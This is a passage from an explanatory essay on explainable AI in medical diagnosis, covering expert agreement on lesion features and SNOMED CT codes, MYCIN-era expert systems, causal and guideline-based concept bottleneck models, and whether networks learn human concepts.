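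In a second part of the study, 116 clinicians, almost all dermatologists, each diagnosed 14 lesions in three phases at least two weeks apart. In the first phase, they worked alone and chose features from the ontology to justify each diagnosis. In the second, they saw the system's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw its features and outlines.

### Scoring the overlap of two lists

Chanda and colleagues compared lists of features by their Sørensen-Dice overlap, which is twice the number of shared features divided by the total length of the two lists. Suppose one dermatologist chooses grey patterns, white lines and polymorphous vessels (blood vessels of several shapes), and another chooses grey patterns and black dots at the edge. They share one feature, so the overlap is

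2 × 1 ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.4

If one dermatologist chooses only grey patterns and another chooses grey patterns and three other features, the overlap is 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 4), which is also 0.4. The first pair saw different things, but this pair may differ only in how thorough they were.

The score doesn't correct for chance either. Three of the ten melanoma features apply only to certain parts of the skin, such as scars or the soles of the feet. If two people each picked two of the other seven at random, their average overlap would be 2 ÷ 7, or 0.29.

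### What "strong alignment" means here

The system's lists had a mean overlap of 0.27 with the clinicians' lists, compared with 0.28 among the clinicians' own lists (5,165 pairs). Chanda and colleagues describe this as strong alignment.

The system differed from the clinicians no more than they differed from one another, and no list could match all of theirs. But an overlap of 0.28 is low. A list of three features and a list of four have an overlap of 0.29 if they share only one. The median overlap was close to zero in both comparisons, so about half the pairs of lists had nothing in common. Equal averages also don't show that the system chooses features as a dermatologist would, because a system that named the most popular features for every lesion might score about the same.

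Some of the disagreement over features came from disagreement over the diagnosis. A clinician who sees a melanoma and one who sees a nevus will rarely choose the same feature, because the ontology gives the two diagnoses largely separate features. Working alone, the clinicians were right about two-thirds of the time. If their errors were independent, two of them would give different diagnoses for about 45% of images, and the overlap in features among pairs who agreed on the diagnosis would be about 0.5. Errors tend to fall on the same hard images, so the real overlap for these pairs is probably lower than 0.5, but it is probably still higher than 0.28.

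When the clinician and the system both diagnosed melanoma, their mean overlap was 0.46, compared with 0.23 when both diagnosed a nevus. Chance may account for part of the gap, because longer lists of features are more likely to overlap. The system always finds at least two melanoma features before it diagnoses melanoma, but one feature can be enough for a nevus.

Another cause was the feature "melanoma simulator", meaning a nevus that looks like a melanoma. One annotator chose it for most of the nevus images. Because the team kept every annotator's choices, it became the system's most common explanation for a nevus, and many clinicians rejected it. The label is much easier to apply when the biopsy result is known, because without a biopsy, a clinician has good reason to call a lesion that looks like melanoma a melanoma.

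The system matched the clinicians more closely on regions than on words. The areas that most influenced it had an overlap of 0.48 with those the clinicians outlined, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary network. Some improvement was likely, since the system was trained to match dermatologists' outlines.

Matches of this kind can also be coincidental. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023) had two dermatologists grade heat maps of 100 melanomas against the criteria they use themselves. A method called LIME had the highest rate of full agreement on asymmetry, 57.5%. But LIME divides an image into irregular patches, which makes its maps nearly always asymmetric, and most melanomas are asymmetric too. Both dermatologists ranked LIME among their two least preferred methods.

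### More trust, but hardly more accuracy

The system's diagnosis made the clinicians more accurate, but its explanations added little:

| | Alone | With the system's diagnosis | With its explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The last gain in accuracy, 0.9 percentage points, was not statistically significant. Accuracy rose for 52 clinicians, fell for 34 and stayed the same for 30. Yet the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%.

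The increase in agreement with wrong diagnoses was not significant either, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9. The study therefore cannot rule out that explanations lead clinicians to accept more of the system's mistakes.

Clinicians' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the system's diagnosis. On a scale from 1 to 10, it averaged 7.6 when they agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed. Having the same reasons as the system mattered much less, with a correlation between trust and overlap in reasons of 0.23 for melanomas and −0.10 for nevi. In the third phase, the system also indicated how strong its evidence was, but the clinicians trusted its uncertain predictions as much as its confident ones.

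Clinicians who took part in scientific discussions about this kind of imaging gained the most from the explanations, and those who rarely used it lost the most. Familiarity with the vocabulary may explain the difference.

### A later gain, and the order of the phases

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find that explanations improved accuracy. They tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists, who diagnosed 16 images each. Balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% with the system's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with explanations. Over 16 images, that 2.8-point gain amounts to less than half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist.

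Every dermatologist first saw the system's diagnoses without explanations. About three weeks later, they saw the same 16 images in the same order, this time with explanations. Either the explanations or the second attempt could therefore have raised accuracy. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may have influenced the second, but cite studies in which doctors were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before. Even without remembering the images, however, a dermatologist may have become used to the task or learned how far to trust the system.

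The 2024 study gives some evidence against a large practice effect, because it used the same order and its last phase added only 0.9 points. But its participants had already been through two rounds and also had to rate their trust and confidence. The later study also used a more accurate system and showed only the system's highest-confidence explanation. Researchers could separate these causes by showing half the participants the explanations first, or by giving a control group the plain diagnoses twice.

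When dermatologists agreed with the system, their eyes rested on an average of 14.2 points per image without explanations and 16.7 with them. They may have examined the lesion more carefully, or there may just have been more on the screen to look at.

### Do other specialists agree more?

Most studies of agreement use kappa, which does correct for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

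If two doctors agree on 80% of images and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022), five dermatologists examined 200 images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas. In *Inter-reader agreement of the BI-RADS CEM lexicon* (Zarcaro, Santonocito and colleagues, 2024), three radiologists described 462 breast lesions on X-rays taken with a contrast agent. They used BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's vocabulary for standardising reports. *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* covers the ultrasound version.

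| Study | Highest kappa for a feature | Lowest kappa for a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues, skin | Shiny white streaks, 0.55 | Structureless brown areas, 0.05 |
| Zarcaro and colleagues, breast X-ray with contrast | Type of enhancement, 0.66 | Pattern of an enhancing asymmetry, 0.25 |
| *Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon*, breast ultrasound | Orientation of the mass, 0.66 | Margin of the mass, 0.33 |

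These disagreements limit what a bottleneck model can offer. Suppose the melanoma system reports grey patterns and polymorphous vessels and diagnoses melanoma. A dermatologist who doesn't see the vessels removes that feature, leaving only one, and the diagnosis changes to nevus. Another dermatologist keeps both features, and the diagnosis stays melanoma. Kappa for polymorphous vessels was 0.48 among the five dermatologists, so this would happen fairly often.

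Radiologists can make good diagnoses even when they agree little on descriptions. Zarcaro and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.36 for three radiologists' final ratings of suspicion, yet each radiologist caught between 88% and 91% of the cancers. They conclude that the disagreement did not affect diagnostic performance, but the share of harmless lesions that the radiologists correctly cleared ranged from 52% to 80%, which greatly affects how many healthy women need a biopsy.

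Kappa can also mislead when almost every case gets the same answer, because chance agreement is then very high. *Independent Multicentre Validation of the 'Six‐Point' Model for Malignant Transformation Risk* found that for 91% of tissue samples, pathologists agreed completely on whether cell nuclei were unusually dark. Kappa was 0.33, while Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently, was 0.94.

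### Coding the same sentence twice

SNOMED CT is a much larger vocabulary, with about 300,000 codes for diseases, procedures and other clinical matters. It is also a full ontology, since it defines many of its concepts in description logic.

In *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* (2018), Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues asked two medically trained annotators to code 20 short clinical texts. Two coding experts then wrote a reference version, which divided the texts into 231 phrases. Both annotators chose exactly the reference codes for 50 of these phrases (21.6%). For another 17, they agreed with each other but not with the reference.

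Professional coders did no better in *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts* (Andrews, Richesson and Krischer, 2007). Three coding companies were sent the same 319 question-and-answer pairs from medical research forms, and their codes showed no significant agreement, even under a very liberal definition of agreement.

Experts agree more often when the material is simpler. In *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2025), two rheumatologists coded lines from the diagnosis lists in hospital letters. Their codes matched exactly for 82% of lines with one diagnosis, but for only 8% of lines with several.

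Exact matching is strict, so Del-Pinto and colleagues also counted the steps between two codes in the SNOMED CT hierarchy. Overall, 73% of the rheumatologists' codes matched exactly and 95% were within three steps. But a small distance doesn't guarantee a similar meaning. One coder recorded "mild colitis" as "disorder of colon", one step from the correct code, and a panel of clinicians judged this too vague to accept. The panel accepted other codes that were more than three steps away.

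### Why the choices differ

Many disagreements are mistakes. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues traced 156 disagreements to human causes, such as typing errors, limited medical knowledge and failure to follow the guidelines. They traced 38 to gaps in the guidelines, 22 to the ontology's structure, 22 to confusing synonyms and 9 to ambiguous language. Better training and search tools could prevent many of the mistakes, but not the disagreements caused by the vocabulary itself.

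One such source is vague boundaries. A brown area has no fixed point at which it becomes "structureless". *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features* (Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues, 2023) avoided most borderline cases by having 25 experts submit typical examples of 31 skin features. Agreement on these images was good to excellent for 14 features, with a score of 0.89 for shiny white streaks and 0.76 for the blue-white veil. The kappas for the same two features in Rodríguez-Lomba's study, which didn't select typical examples, were 0.55 and 0.35. The two studies may have used different statistics, but the gap suggests that experts agree on what a typical case looks like and disagree about where the category ends.

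A new term can have the same problem. Radiologists agreed least about "enhancing asymmetry", which the contrast version of BI-RADS introduced in 2022. Zarcaro and colleagues suggest that the radiologists confused it with "asymmetry", an older term with a different definition.

Experts may also choose different levels of detail. *Evaluating alignment quality between iconic language and reference terminologies using similarity metrics* compared icons that represent the same medical terms in two vocabularies. The icons matched exactly for 65% of terms, but their average Dice overlap was 0.90. When the experts had made errors, they had generally chosen icons that were correct but less precise than the alternative. SNOMED CT allows many such differences, since it has 2,539 terms related to diabetes, according to *On the Annotation of Health Care Pathways*, and no explicit diagnostic criteria to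 separate them.

A reasoner could reconcile some of these choices if SNOMED CT contained the necessary definitions. For example, one annotator coded "former smoker" as "ex-smoker", and the other as "smoker" plus "in the past". SNOMED CT doesn't define "ex-smoker" as a combination of the other two, so a reasoner wouldn't treat the answers as equal. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues found no disagreement in their data that logical reasoning could resolve. Andrews, Patrick and colleagues (2008), in *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts*, also tried to compute which differing codes were equivalent, but the data still weren't acceptably comparable.

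Finally, many medical vocabularies were made for records or billing. ICD-10, the successor to the codes in Doctor XAI, covers only diagnoses, so it can record what a doctor concluded but often not what the doctor saw. Record codes also don't necessarily match the ideas that doctors use in decisions. In *Coding Systems for Clinical Decision Support*, a single drug concept required a median of 108 SNOMED CT codes. Del-Pinto and colleagues add that the same code may be precise enough to find everyone with arthritis but too vague to find patients with one subtype; an explanation may need more detail than either task.

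### What to do when experts differ

If three of five dermatologists see grey patterns in a lesion and two do not, a developer has to turn their answers into a training label.

The most inclusive rule marks the feature as present if anyone saw it, as Chanda and colleagues did. This keeps subtle findings that most people miss, but it also lets one person's habits influence the system, as happened with "melanoma simulator". The strictest rule requires everyone to agree. *Comparative Dermoscopic Analysis of Melanoma In Situ Versus Thin Invasive Melanoma* counted a feature only if both observers reported it. If each observer independently notices 70% of the true cases, this rule keeps only 49% of them.

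A majority vote mislabels fewer images when errors are random. It would mark the grey patterns as present, just as if all five experts had seen them, and discard the minority view even if the two dissenters were the most skilled. A third expert can break ties between two observers, as in *Lesion- and Patient-Related Variables May Provide Additional Clues during Dermoscopic Assessment*, but that person then decides all the difficult cases.

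Experts can also discuss each case until they settle on an answer. Del-Pinto and colleagues used a panel of four clinicians, with an outside doctor to decide when they disagreed. This takes so much time that their final reference set had only 102 diagnoses. The panel included the two original coders and could see their codes, so the reference set may favour the coders' original answers.

If experts disagree because they learned different terms, a system could offer several vocabularies. Dermatologists have two for skin lesions, one metaphorical ("blue-white veil") and one that describes shapes and colours. Chanda and colleagues chose mainly descriptive terms and warn that choosing one terminology may alienate users of the other. But a second vocabulary needs its own annotations or a translation from the first, and translations lose detail. When two coders linked a Swedish list of diagnoses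 to SNOMED CT in *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10*, each judged about 12% or 13% of the links only partly right. Two doctors using different vocabularies would also find it harder to compare the explanations they receive.

The remaining option is to model the disagreement. The label for grey patterns would be 0.6, and the network would learn to predict the share of dermatologists who would report them. The 2025 eye-tracking study did something similar with diagnoses. It measured how difficult an image was by the entropy of the dermatologists' answers, which is highest when they split evenly.

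A system that predicts the share of experts who report a feature could warn users that the feature is controversial. But it needs many annotators per image, because with two annotators the share can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. It also can't show who is right, since a feature that 60% of experts report may be clearly present but easy to miss, or its presence may depend on how it is defined. In a bottleneck model, shares also bring back the risk of leakage, and rounding them to yes or no would erase the disagreement.

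## Can an ontology capture the way experts reason?

Even if dermatologists agreed on every feature of every mole, a list of features would not show how they reach a diagnosis from them. In the 1970s, researchers tried to record that step too by interviewing specialists and writing what they learned as rules in programs called expert systems. These programs contained no neural network, so their explanations used the specialists' terms and matched what the program did. But the explanations still left out much of what a specialist would tell a student.

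### What MYCIN could explain

MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. Its rule 543 covers meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain, when there is only circumstantial evidence of the cause. In simplified form, the rule is that if the meningitis is bacterial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The numbers reflect both how likely an organism is and how important it is to consider when choosing a treatment.

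MYCIN works backwards from its goal. To identify the organism, it tries every rule that could name one and asks the doctor about any condition it can't work out. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey gives an example where MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against infection). If the doctor types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed, and prints the rule that connects the two. A second WHY leads to the next goal, finding out whether the patient has received corticosteroids. A third leads to rule 543 and the search for the organism. The HOW command shows which rules or answers led to a conclusion.

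According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, this feature grew out of a debugging command that displayed the current rule in program code. The researchers later translated the rules into English. A WHY answer is faithful because it prints the rule in use, but it doesn't explain why steroids should point to *E. coli*.

### What a teacher would add

Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, built a program that used its rules to teach medical students and found that the rules lacked, among other things, their causal grounds. For example, steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. One rule was not to give tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN contained this rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug collects in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can break the rule if the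 infection might kill the child and no other drug is available.

Categories were missing too. One rule goes straight from a low white blood cell count to three kinds of bacteria. Clancey filled in the steps:

low white cell count → leukopenia → immunosuppression → compromised host → infection by organisms normally found in the body → gram-negative rods → *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella*

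MYCIN had no entry for "leukopenia" and did not record that *E. coli* is a bacterium. An ontology could supply most of these missing links, since they mainly describe what kind of thing something is or what causes it.

The order of MYCIN's questions often had no medical reason, because MYCIN tried rules in the order people had entered them. If a doctor wanted to know why MYCIN asked about alcohol before steroids, the accurate answer would be that someone had entered the alcohol rule first, but that answer would be useless to a student.

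The alcohol rule also requires the patient to be over 17. This condition only stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. It is not evidence, but in the printed rule it looks just like the medical conditions.

### Recording the strategy and the reasons

To build a better system, Clancey and a colleague recorded Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher. Much of Beckett's advice contained no medical terms. He told students to ask some general questions before focusing on one area, and to consider serious causes as well as common ones. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes the new system, NEOMYCIN, which stores this kind of advice as metarules, or rules about how to use medical knowledge.

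One metarule in NEOMYCIN is to pursue the unusual causes of a disease if there are any. A separate knowledge base lists the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. The program can therefore explain a question by giving the strategy behind it, and the same strategy can work with a different set of diseases. To separate the strategy from the medical knowledge, the team needed many hours with the people who wrote MYCIN's rules to find out what each condition was for.

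In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) recorded the causal grounds instead. His example was a program that sets doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. When a doctor asked the old program why it needed the patient's calcium level, it replied that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium, as part of checking sensitivities, as part of beginning therapy. The new program replied that it was trying to prevent poisoning. High calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over its rhythm, which can be life-threatening, so the program lowers the dose if calcium is high.

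XPLAIN can give this answer because it writes the dosing program itself, using a model of the facts, including what causes what, and a set of principles for action, such as "if a finding adds to a drug's dangers and the patient has it, give less of the drug". XPLAIN searches the model for findings that fit this principle and identifies high calcium and low potassium. It then writes a check for each and records how every step follows from the goal of giving digitalis safely.

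These recorded reasons produced the program, so they aren't justifications added later. The approach doesn't carry over to neural networks, because nobody writes them from stated principles. XPLAIN also did not deal with misunderstood terms. In Swartout's informal trials, one user didn't know whether "stable" kidney function could be abnormal.

### How doctors reach a diagnosis

Clancey's account of clinical reasoning is based largely on interviews and recordings of a small number of physicians, so it is closer to careful observation than to experiment. It does show which parts of their reasoning a class hierarchy can represent.

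Doctors often recognise a pattern before they have enough evidence to establish a diagnosis. In one trial of the teaching program, a student suggested that a 34-year-old might be infected with *Neisseria*, citing the patient's age. The program rejected this, although one of MYCIN's rules linked *Neisseria* to ages 15 to 55. MYCIN couldn't apply that rule until it had established that the patient had bacterial meningitis, whereas the student had jumped ahead from a few hints. A class hierarchy can represent bacterial meningitis as a kind of meningitis, but it can't express that some facts are typical of the disease or should bring it to mind.

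Doctors also know the typical story of a disease, which Clancey calls a script. In a bacterial infection, an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. Alcoholism fits into this story because it can let organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs. This explains only one step, and a doctor assumes the others. A class hierarchy can't put the steps in order, but a fuller ontology can link them with relations such as "precedes" and "causes". Even then, a standard description logic would treat the other steps as unknown.

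A class hierarchy is most useful for comparing rival diagnoses. Clancey cites 1978 research by Elstein and colleagues that describes doctors as forming hypotheses and choosing questions to test them. NEOMYCIN can start with a suspected disease in the middle of its hierarchy, move up to broad alternatives and then down to more specific ones. It also classifies the same diseases in several ways, such as by organ and by how they develop over time, and searches for a question that separates the remaining candidates.

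The hierarchy provides the groups and the metarules determine how to use them, but neither specifies how strongly a finding favours one disease over another. The groups also depend on their purpose. NEOMYCIN doesn't distinguish between types of viral meningitis, because doctors treat them all the same way.

A hierarchy can record an expert's conclusions but not the skill of reaching them. Some of what doctors know is tacit, meaning they use it but cannot put it into words. When the MYCIN team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't.

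Clancey (1993) points out in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that making such knowledge explicit can also have drawbacks. "Ask general questions" works well as loose advice. If it were replaced with exact conditions, such as that the doctor is in a hurry and the finding is rare, the program would need more information and would no longer follow the advice in other situations where it might help. By this time, Clancey called a disease taxonomy "a partial model of a practice" and no longer thought of a knowledge base as a copy of what is in an expert's head. He wanted students to learn when a taxonomy misleads and how doctors settle disagreements about it.

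### XpertCausal: diseases as causes of findings

Most bottleneck models go from findings to diseases. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, instead built a model, XpertCausal, in which diseases cause findings. A network first estimates 11 concepts from a chest X-ray, such as "enlarged heart" and "opacities" (areas that look paler than they should). A radiologist drew up a table that rates the link between each concept and each of six labels (five diseases and "no relevant finding") as strong, weak or absent. The chance that a patient has a particular finding is then

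1 − (1 − λ) × Π (1 − η)

where Π multiplies the terms for all the diseases the patient has. For each disease, η is the chance that it produces the finding, and λ is the chance that the finding appears for some other reason. This formula, called noisy-OR, treats the causes as independent, so the finding is missing only if every cause fails to produce it. Training adjusts η, but keeps it at zero wherever the radiologist marked no link.

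Suppose that 20% of patients have pneumonia and, independently, 10% have cardiac failure (all numbers here are invented). Pneumonia produces opacities with η = 0.5, and cardiac failure with η = 0.4. Only cardiac failure enlarges the heart, with η = 0.8, and λ is 0.1 for both findings. The probability of opacities in a patient with both diseases is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.73.

The model has to reason in the opposite direction, from findings to diseases, and it does this with Bayes' rule. For each combination of diseases, it multiplies how common the combination is by the chance that it would produce the findings. If the X-ray shows both opacities and an enlarged heart, the results are:

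| Diseases | Share of patients | Chance of opacities | Chance of enlarged heart | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| Pneumonia only | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Cardiac failure only | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.030 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.012 |

The products add up to 0.059. The two rows with cardiac failure make up 0.042 of this, so its probability is 0.042 ÷ 0.059, or 71%. Pneumonia has a probability of 37%. With only the opacities as evidence, it would be 51%. The enlarged heart lowers the probability of pneumonia because it makes cardiac failure more likely, and cardiac failure can also account for the opacities. This calculation resembles the way a doctor compares rival diagnoses, and a class hierarchy cannot perform it.

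The method is much older than today's image networks. QMR-DT, published in 1990, reworked a diagnostic program called Quick Medical Reference using the same noisy-OR links and Bayes' rule. It could not read images, so someone had to supply the findings. XpertCausal uses a network to supply them as estimated probabilities instead of yes-or-no findings.

Rafferty and colleagues used 40,083 chest X-rays with written reports and kept a tenth for testing. They compared XpertCausal with three other models. Calibration error is the gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right.

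| Model | How it reaches a diagnosis | AUROC | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | Noisy-OR, links limited by the radiologist's table | 0.797 | 0.711 | 0.008 |
| Causal (Learned) | Noisy-OR, all links learned from data | 0.763 | 0.685 | 0.010 |
| XpertXAI | Decision tree from concepts to diseases | 0.736 | 0.680 | 0.025 |
| InceptionV3 | Directly from the image | 0.683 | 0.612 | 0.038 |

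The radiologist's table seems to have helped, since the first two models differ only in whether they use it. The benefit of treating diseases as causes is less certain. Decision trees often give coarse probabilities, which could explain XpertXAI's lower scores. A better comparison would be a model that predicts diseases from concepts with smoother probabilities. The fourth model had no concept labels to learn from, which may be why it did worst.

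Without the table, the model learned some strange links, including one of 0.46 from pneumothorax (air around the lung) to "unremarkable". A program had extracted all the labels from phrases in the reports, and a report on a pneumothorax may well describe the heart as unremarkable. XpertCausal could not learn this link because the table rules it out. Rafferty and colleagues also report that XpertCausal's links match the radiologist's ratings more closely, but much of that match comes from starting its training with those ratings.

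XpertCausal explains a diagnosis by listing the concepts that contributed most to it. When the lists were short, XpertCausal's included more of the concepts in the radiologist's report than the other models' did. But two of the concepts that point to pneumonia are "infection" and "pneumonitis", which are closer to diagnoses than to things a doctor can see on an X-ray. The table also reflects one radiologist's judgment, and others might well have filled it in differently.

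### MedCBR: adding a clinical guideline

Clinical guidelines record some expert reasoning. Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, added a guideline to MedCBR, a breast cancer model. They argue that subtle cues in an image may concern a radiologist even when each feature looks harmless, and that ordinary bottleneck models can't capture this.

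During training, a language model that accepts images writes a report on each scan, using the correct concepts and a guideline based on BI-RADS. An image network learns to match scans with these reports and to predict the concepts and the diagnosis. For a new scan, a second language model writes an explanation from the predicted diagnosis and concepts and the guideline.

MedCBR had an AUROC of 94.2% on ultrasound and 84.0% on mammograms. A similar network that had to make its diagnosis from the concepts alone, without the reports, scored 91.8% and 81.8%.

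MedCBR avoids that loss because it predicts the concepts and the diagnosis from the same image features, rather than basing the diagnosis on the concepts. If a radiologist removed "spiculated margins" from the list of concepts, the diagnosis would stay the same. The second language model explains a diagnosis it didn't make, and its instructions begin "Assuming the diagnosis is correct". Its explanation is therefore a plausible justification for the diagnosis and doesn't describe how the network reached it.

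The published examples show how flexible these justifications can be. In one mammogram, MedCBR found several suspicious features but correctly predicted a benign lesion, and the generated explanation was that such features can be compatible with low risk. In another, it wrongly predicted cancer, and the explanation was that the lesion's regular shape did not rule cancer out. In a test on birds, the network labelled the upper tail of an orange-crowned warbler as orange, and the language model's explanation was that this might be the faint orange crown in the field guide. But the language model doesn't always support the answer. It rejected one bird identification because too many concepts conflicted with the guide.

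A radiologist graded the explanations for 20 cases on whether they interpreted the concepts correctly, combined them sensibly and chose the right BI-RADS category. On ultrasound, MedCBR scored 95%, 98% and 86%. MedGemma, a general medical model, scored 100%, 100% and 99%, even though it detected only 35% of cancers to MedCBR's 83%. So the grades measure how well an explanation follows the guideline, which a model can do perfectly while misreading the scan. A more direct test would give the language model the same concepts with the opposite diagnosis. If the new explanation were just as convincing, readers could learn little from either.

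### Does an explanation have to match the expert's thinking?

MYCIN's developers did not set out to imitate doctors. Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that a system like MYCIN "need not be a psychological model", as long as it and the expert use similar knowledge to reach similar answers. By that standard, an explanation can succeed without copying the expert's thinking if it lets the expert check the decision.

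This is a reasonable standard for most medical uses. It is also more practical, because nobody can confirm that an explanation copies doctors' reasoning if doctors can't fully describe it. Radiologists can see on an X-ray whether the heart is enlarged, even though they don't reason by calculating noisy-OR products. In XpertCausal, correcting that concept would change the probabilities of the diseases. Teaching requires more, because students need a strategy they can follow.

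Some explanations let people check only part of a decision. A radiologist can verify each finding in a MedCBR explanation and judge whether the findings support the diagnosis. If they do, the radiologist has a good argument for the diagnosis, however the network arrived at it. But the radiologist still can't tell whether the network relied on those findings or on something irrelevant in the image, and so doesn't know whether to trust it on the next patient.

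An expert may also need to know the reasons behind a rule to judge whether it applies. Clancey describes an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus from the San Joaquin Valley. Unusual winds had carried it to people who had never visited the valley. MYCIN's rules could not diagnose such cases, and printing the rules would not have shown why, though a doctor who understood how the disease spreads could work out the diagnosis.

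Checking is easier when experts already follow a written procedure. To assess whether a brain tumour is responding to treatment, doctors compare two scans using criteria called RANO 2.0. One criterion for progression is that the tumour's volume has grown by at least 40%. *TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) builds these criteria into a bottleneck model. Its network estimates the tumour's size on both scans, and fixed formulas calculate the change. If the estimates are 10 and 15 cm³, the growth is 50% and the model marks the criterion as met. If a doctor corrects the second volume to 13 cm³, the growth falls to 30% and the model no longer marks the criterion as met.

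Even here, a small trained network makes the final decision, and Tarek and colleagues acknowledge that it may receive information beyond the measurements. With only 361 pairs of scans, TRACE had an F1 score of 0.48 for the four possible responses and 0.71 for progression alone. The written criteria are also incomplete. Treatment can make a tumour look as if it is growing when it isn't, and conventional scans often can't show the difference, so doctors still need judgment that the formulas don't contain.

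## What if a model uses categories that people lack?

Radiologists, biologists and Wikipedia's editors wrote the vocabularies described so far. Explaining a network with any of them assumes that the network uses the same categories as people, a conjecture that Dalal and colleagues called unfounded. But their own method also searches classes that people named, so it can't find a category that nobody has thought of.

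### Reasons to expect a match, and reasons to doubt it

Many networks learn from text that people wrote or photographs that people labeled, so human categories help them predict the right answer. Some categories also reflect patterns in the world. Feathers, beaks and wings tend to occur together, so a network could learn the category "bird" without anyone naming it.

Chess is a good test case because a program can learn it without human examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the trained network's activations.

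Another argument is that separately trained networks often develop similar representations, which suggests that the categories come from the world rather than from any one network's design. But networks could share a category that no person uses. Some people also expect models to share more of our concepts as they grow. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) reject this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can still drastically change a model's answer, and they expect the gap between models' concepts and ours to widen once models outperform people.

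Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found a weaker match in another network, which plays at grandmaster level (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, 2025). They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations". A simpler explanation is that these layers discard details that no longer matter for choosing a move.

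Even high accuracy doesn't show that the network uses a concept to decide. Both chess studies looked for human concepts, so low scores can show that those concepts are missing, but not what the network uses instead.

### Splitting activations without a list of concepts

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need such a list. It is a small network that learns to copy another network's activations after passing them through a layer of its own, usually a much wider one, in which only a few units are active at once. Researchers call these units features. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, give the calculation, which in simplified notation is

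h = ReLU(E(a − b) + c)

â = Dh + b

Here a is the list of original activations, h the list of feature values and â the copy. E and D are weights, b and c are constants, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

The first part penalises a bad copy, and the second penalises using many features.

Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, the constants are zero, and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can copy the activations by setting the first two features to 3 and 4, or by setting only the third to 5, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. Both copies are perfect, but the feature values add up to 7 in the first and 5 in the second, so training favours the single feature.

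Two neurons can represent three features, as long as those features rarely occur together. This is called superposition, and it could explain why some neurons respond to many unrelated things.

Researchers choose how many features a sparse autoencoder has, so that number doesn't show how many concepts the network has. *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas*, from the research organisation Biohub, reports finding 16,384 features in its protein model, but that is the width of the autoencoder's layer. Biohub has also released autoencoders with other levels of detail. A forum post on the same family of models, *weird features in protein llms the gram lens*, adds that sparse autoencoders may miss some unusual features.

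### What protein models contain

A protein is a chain of amino acids. A protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain, and nobody tells it what any part of a protein does. Biologists have recorded much of what is known about these functions in databases such as Swiss-Prot, so researchers can compare a model's features with an existing vocabulary.

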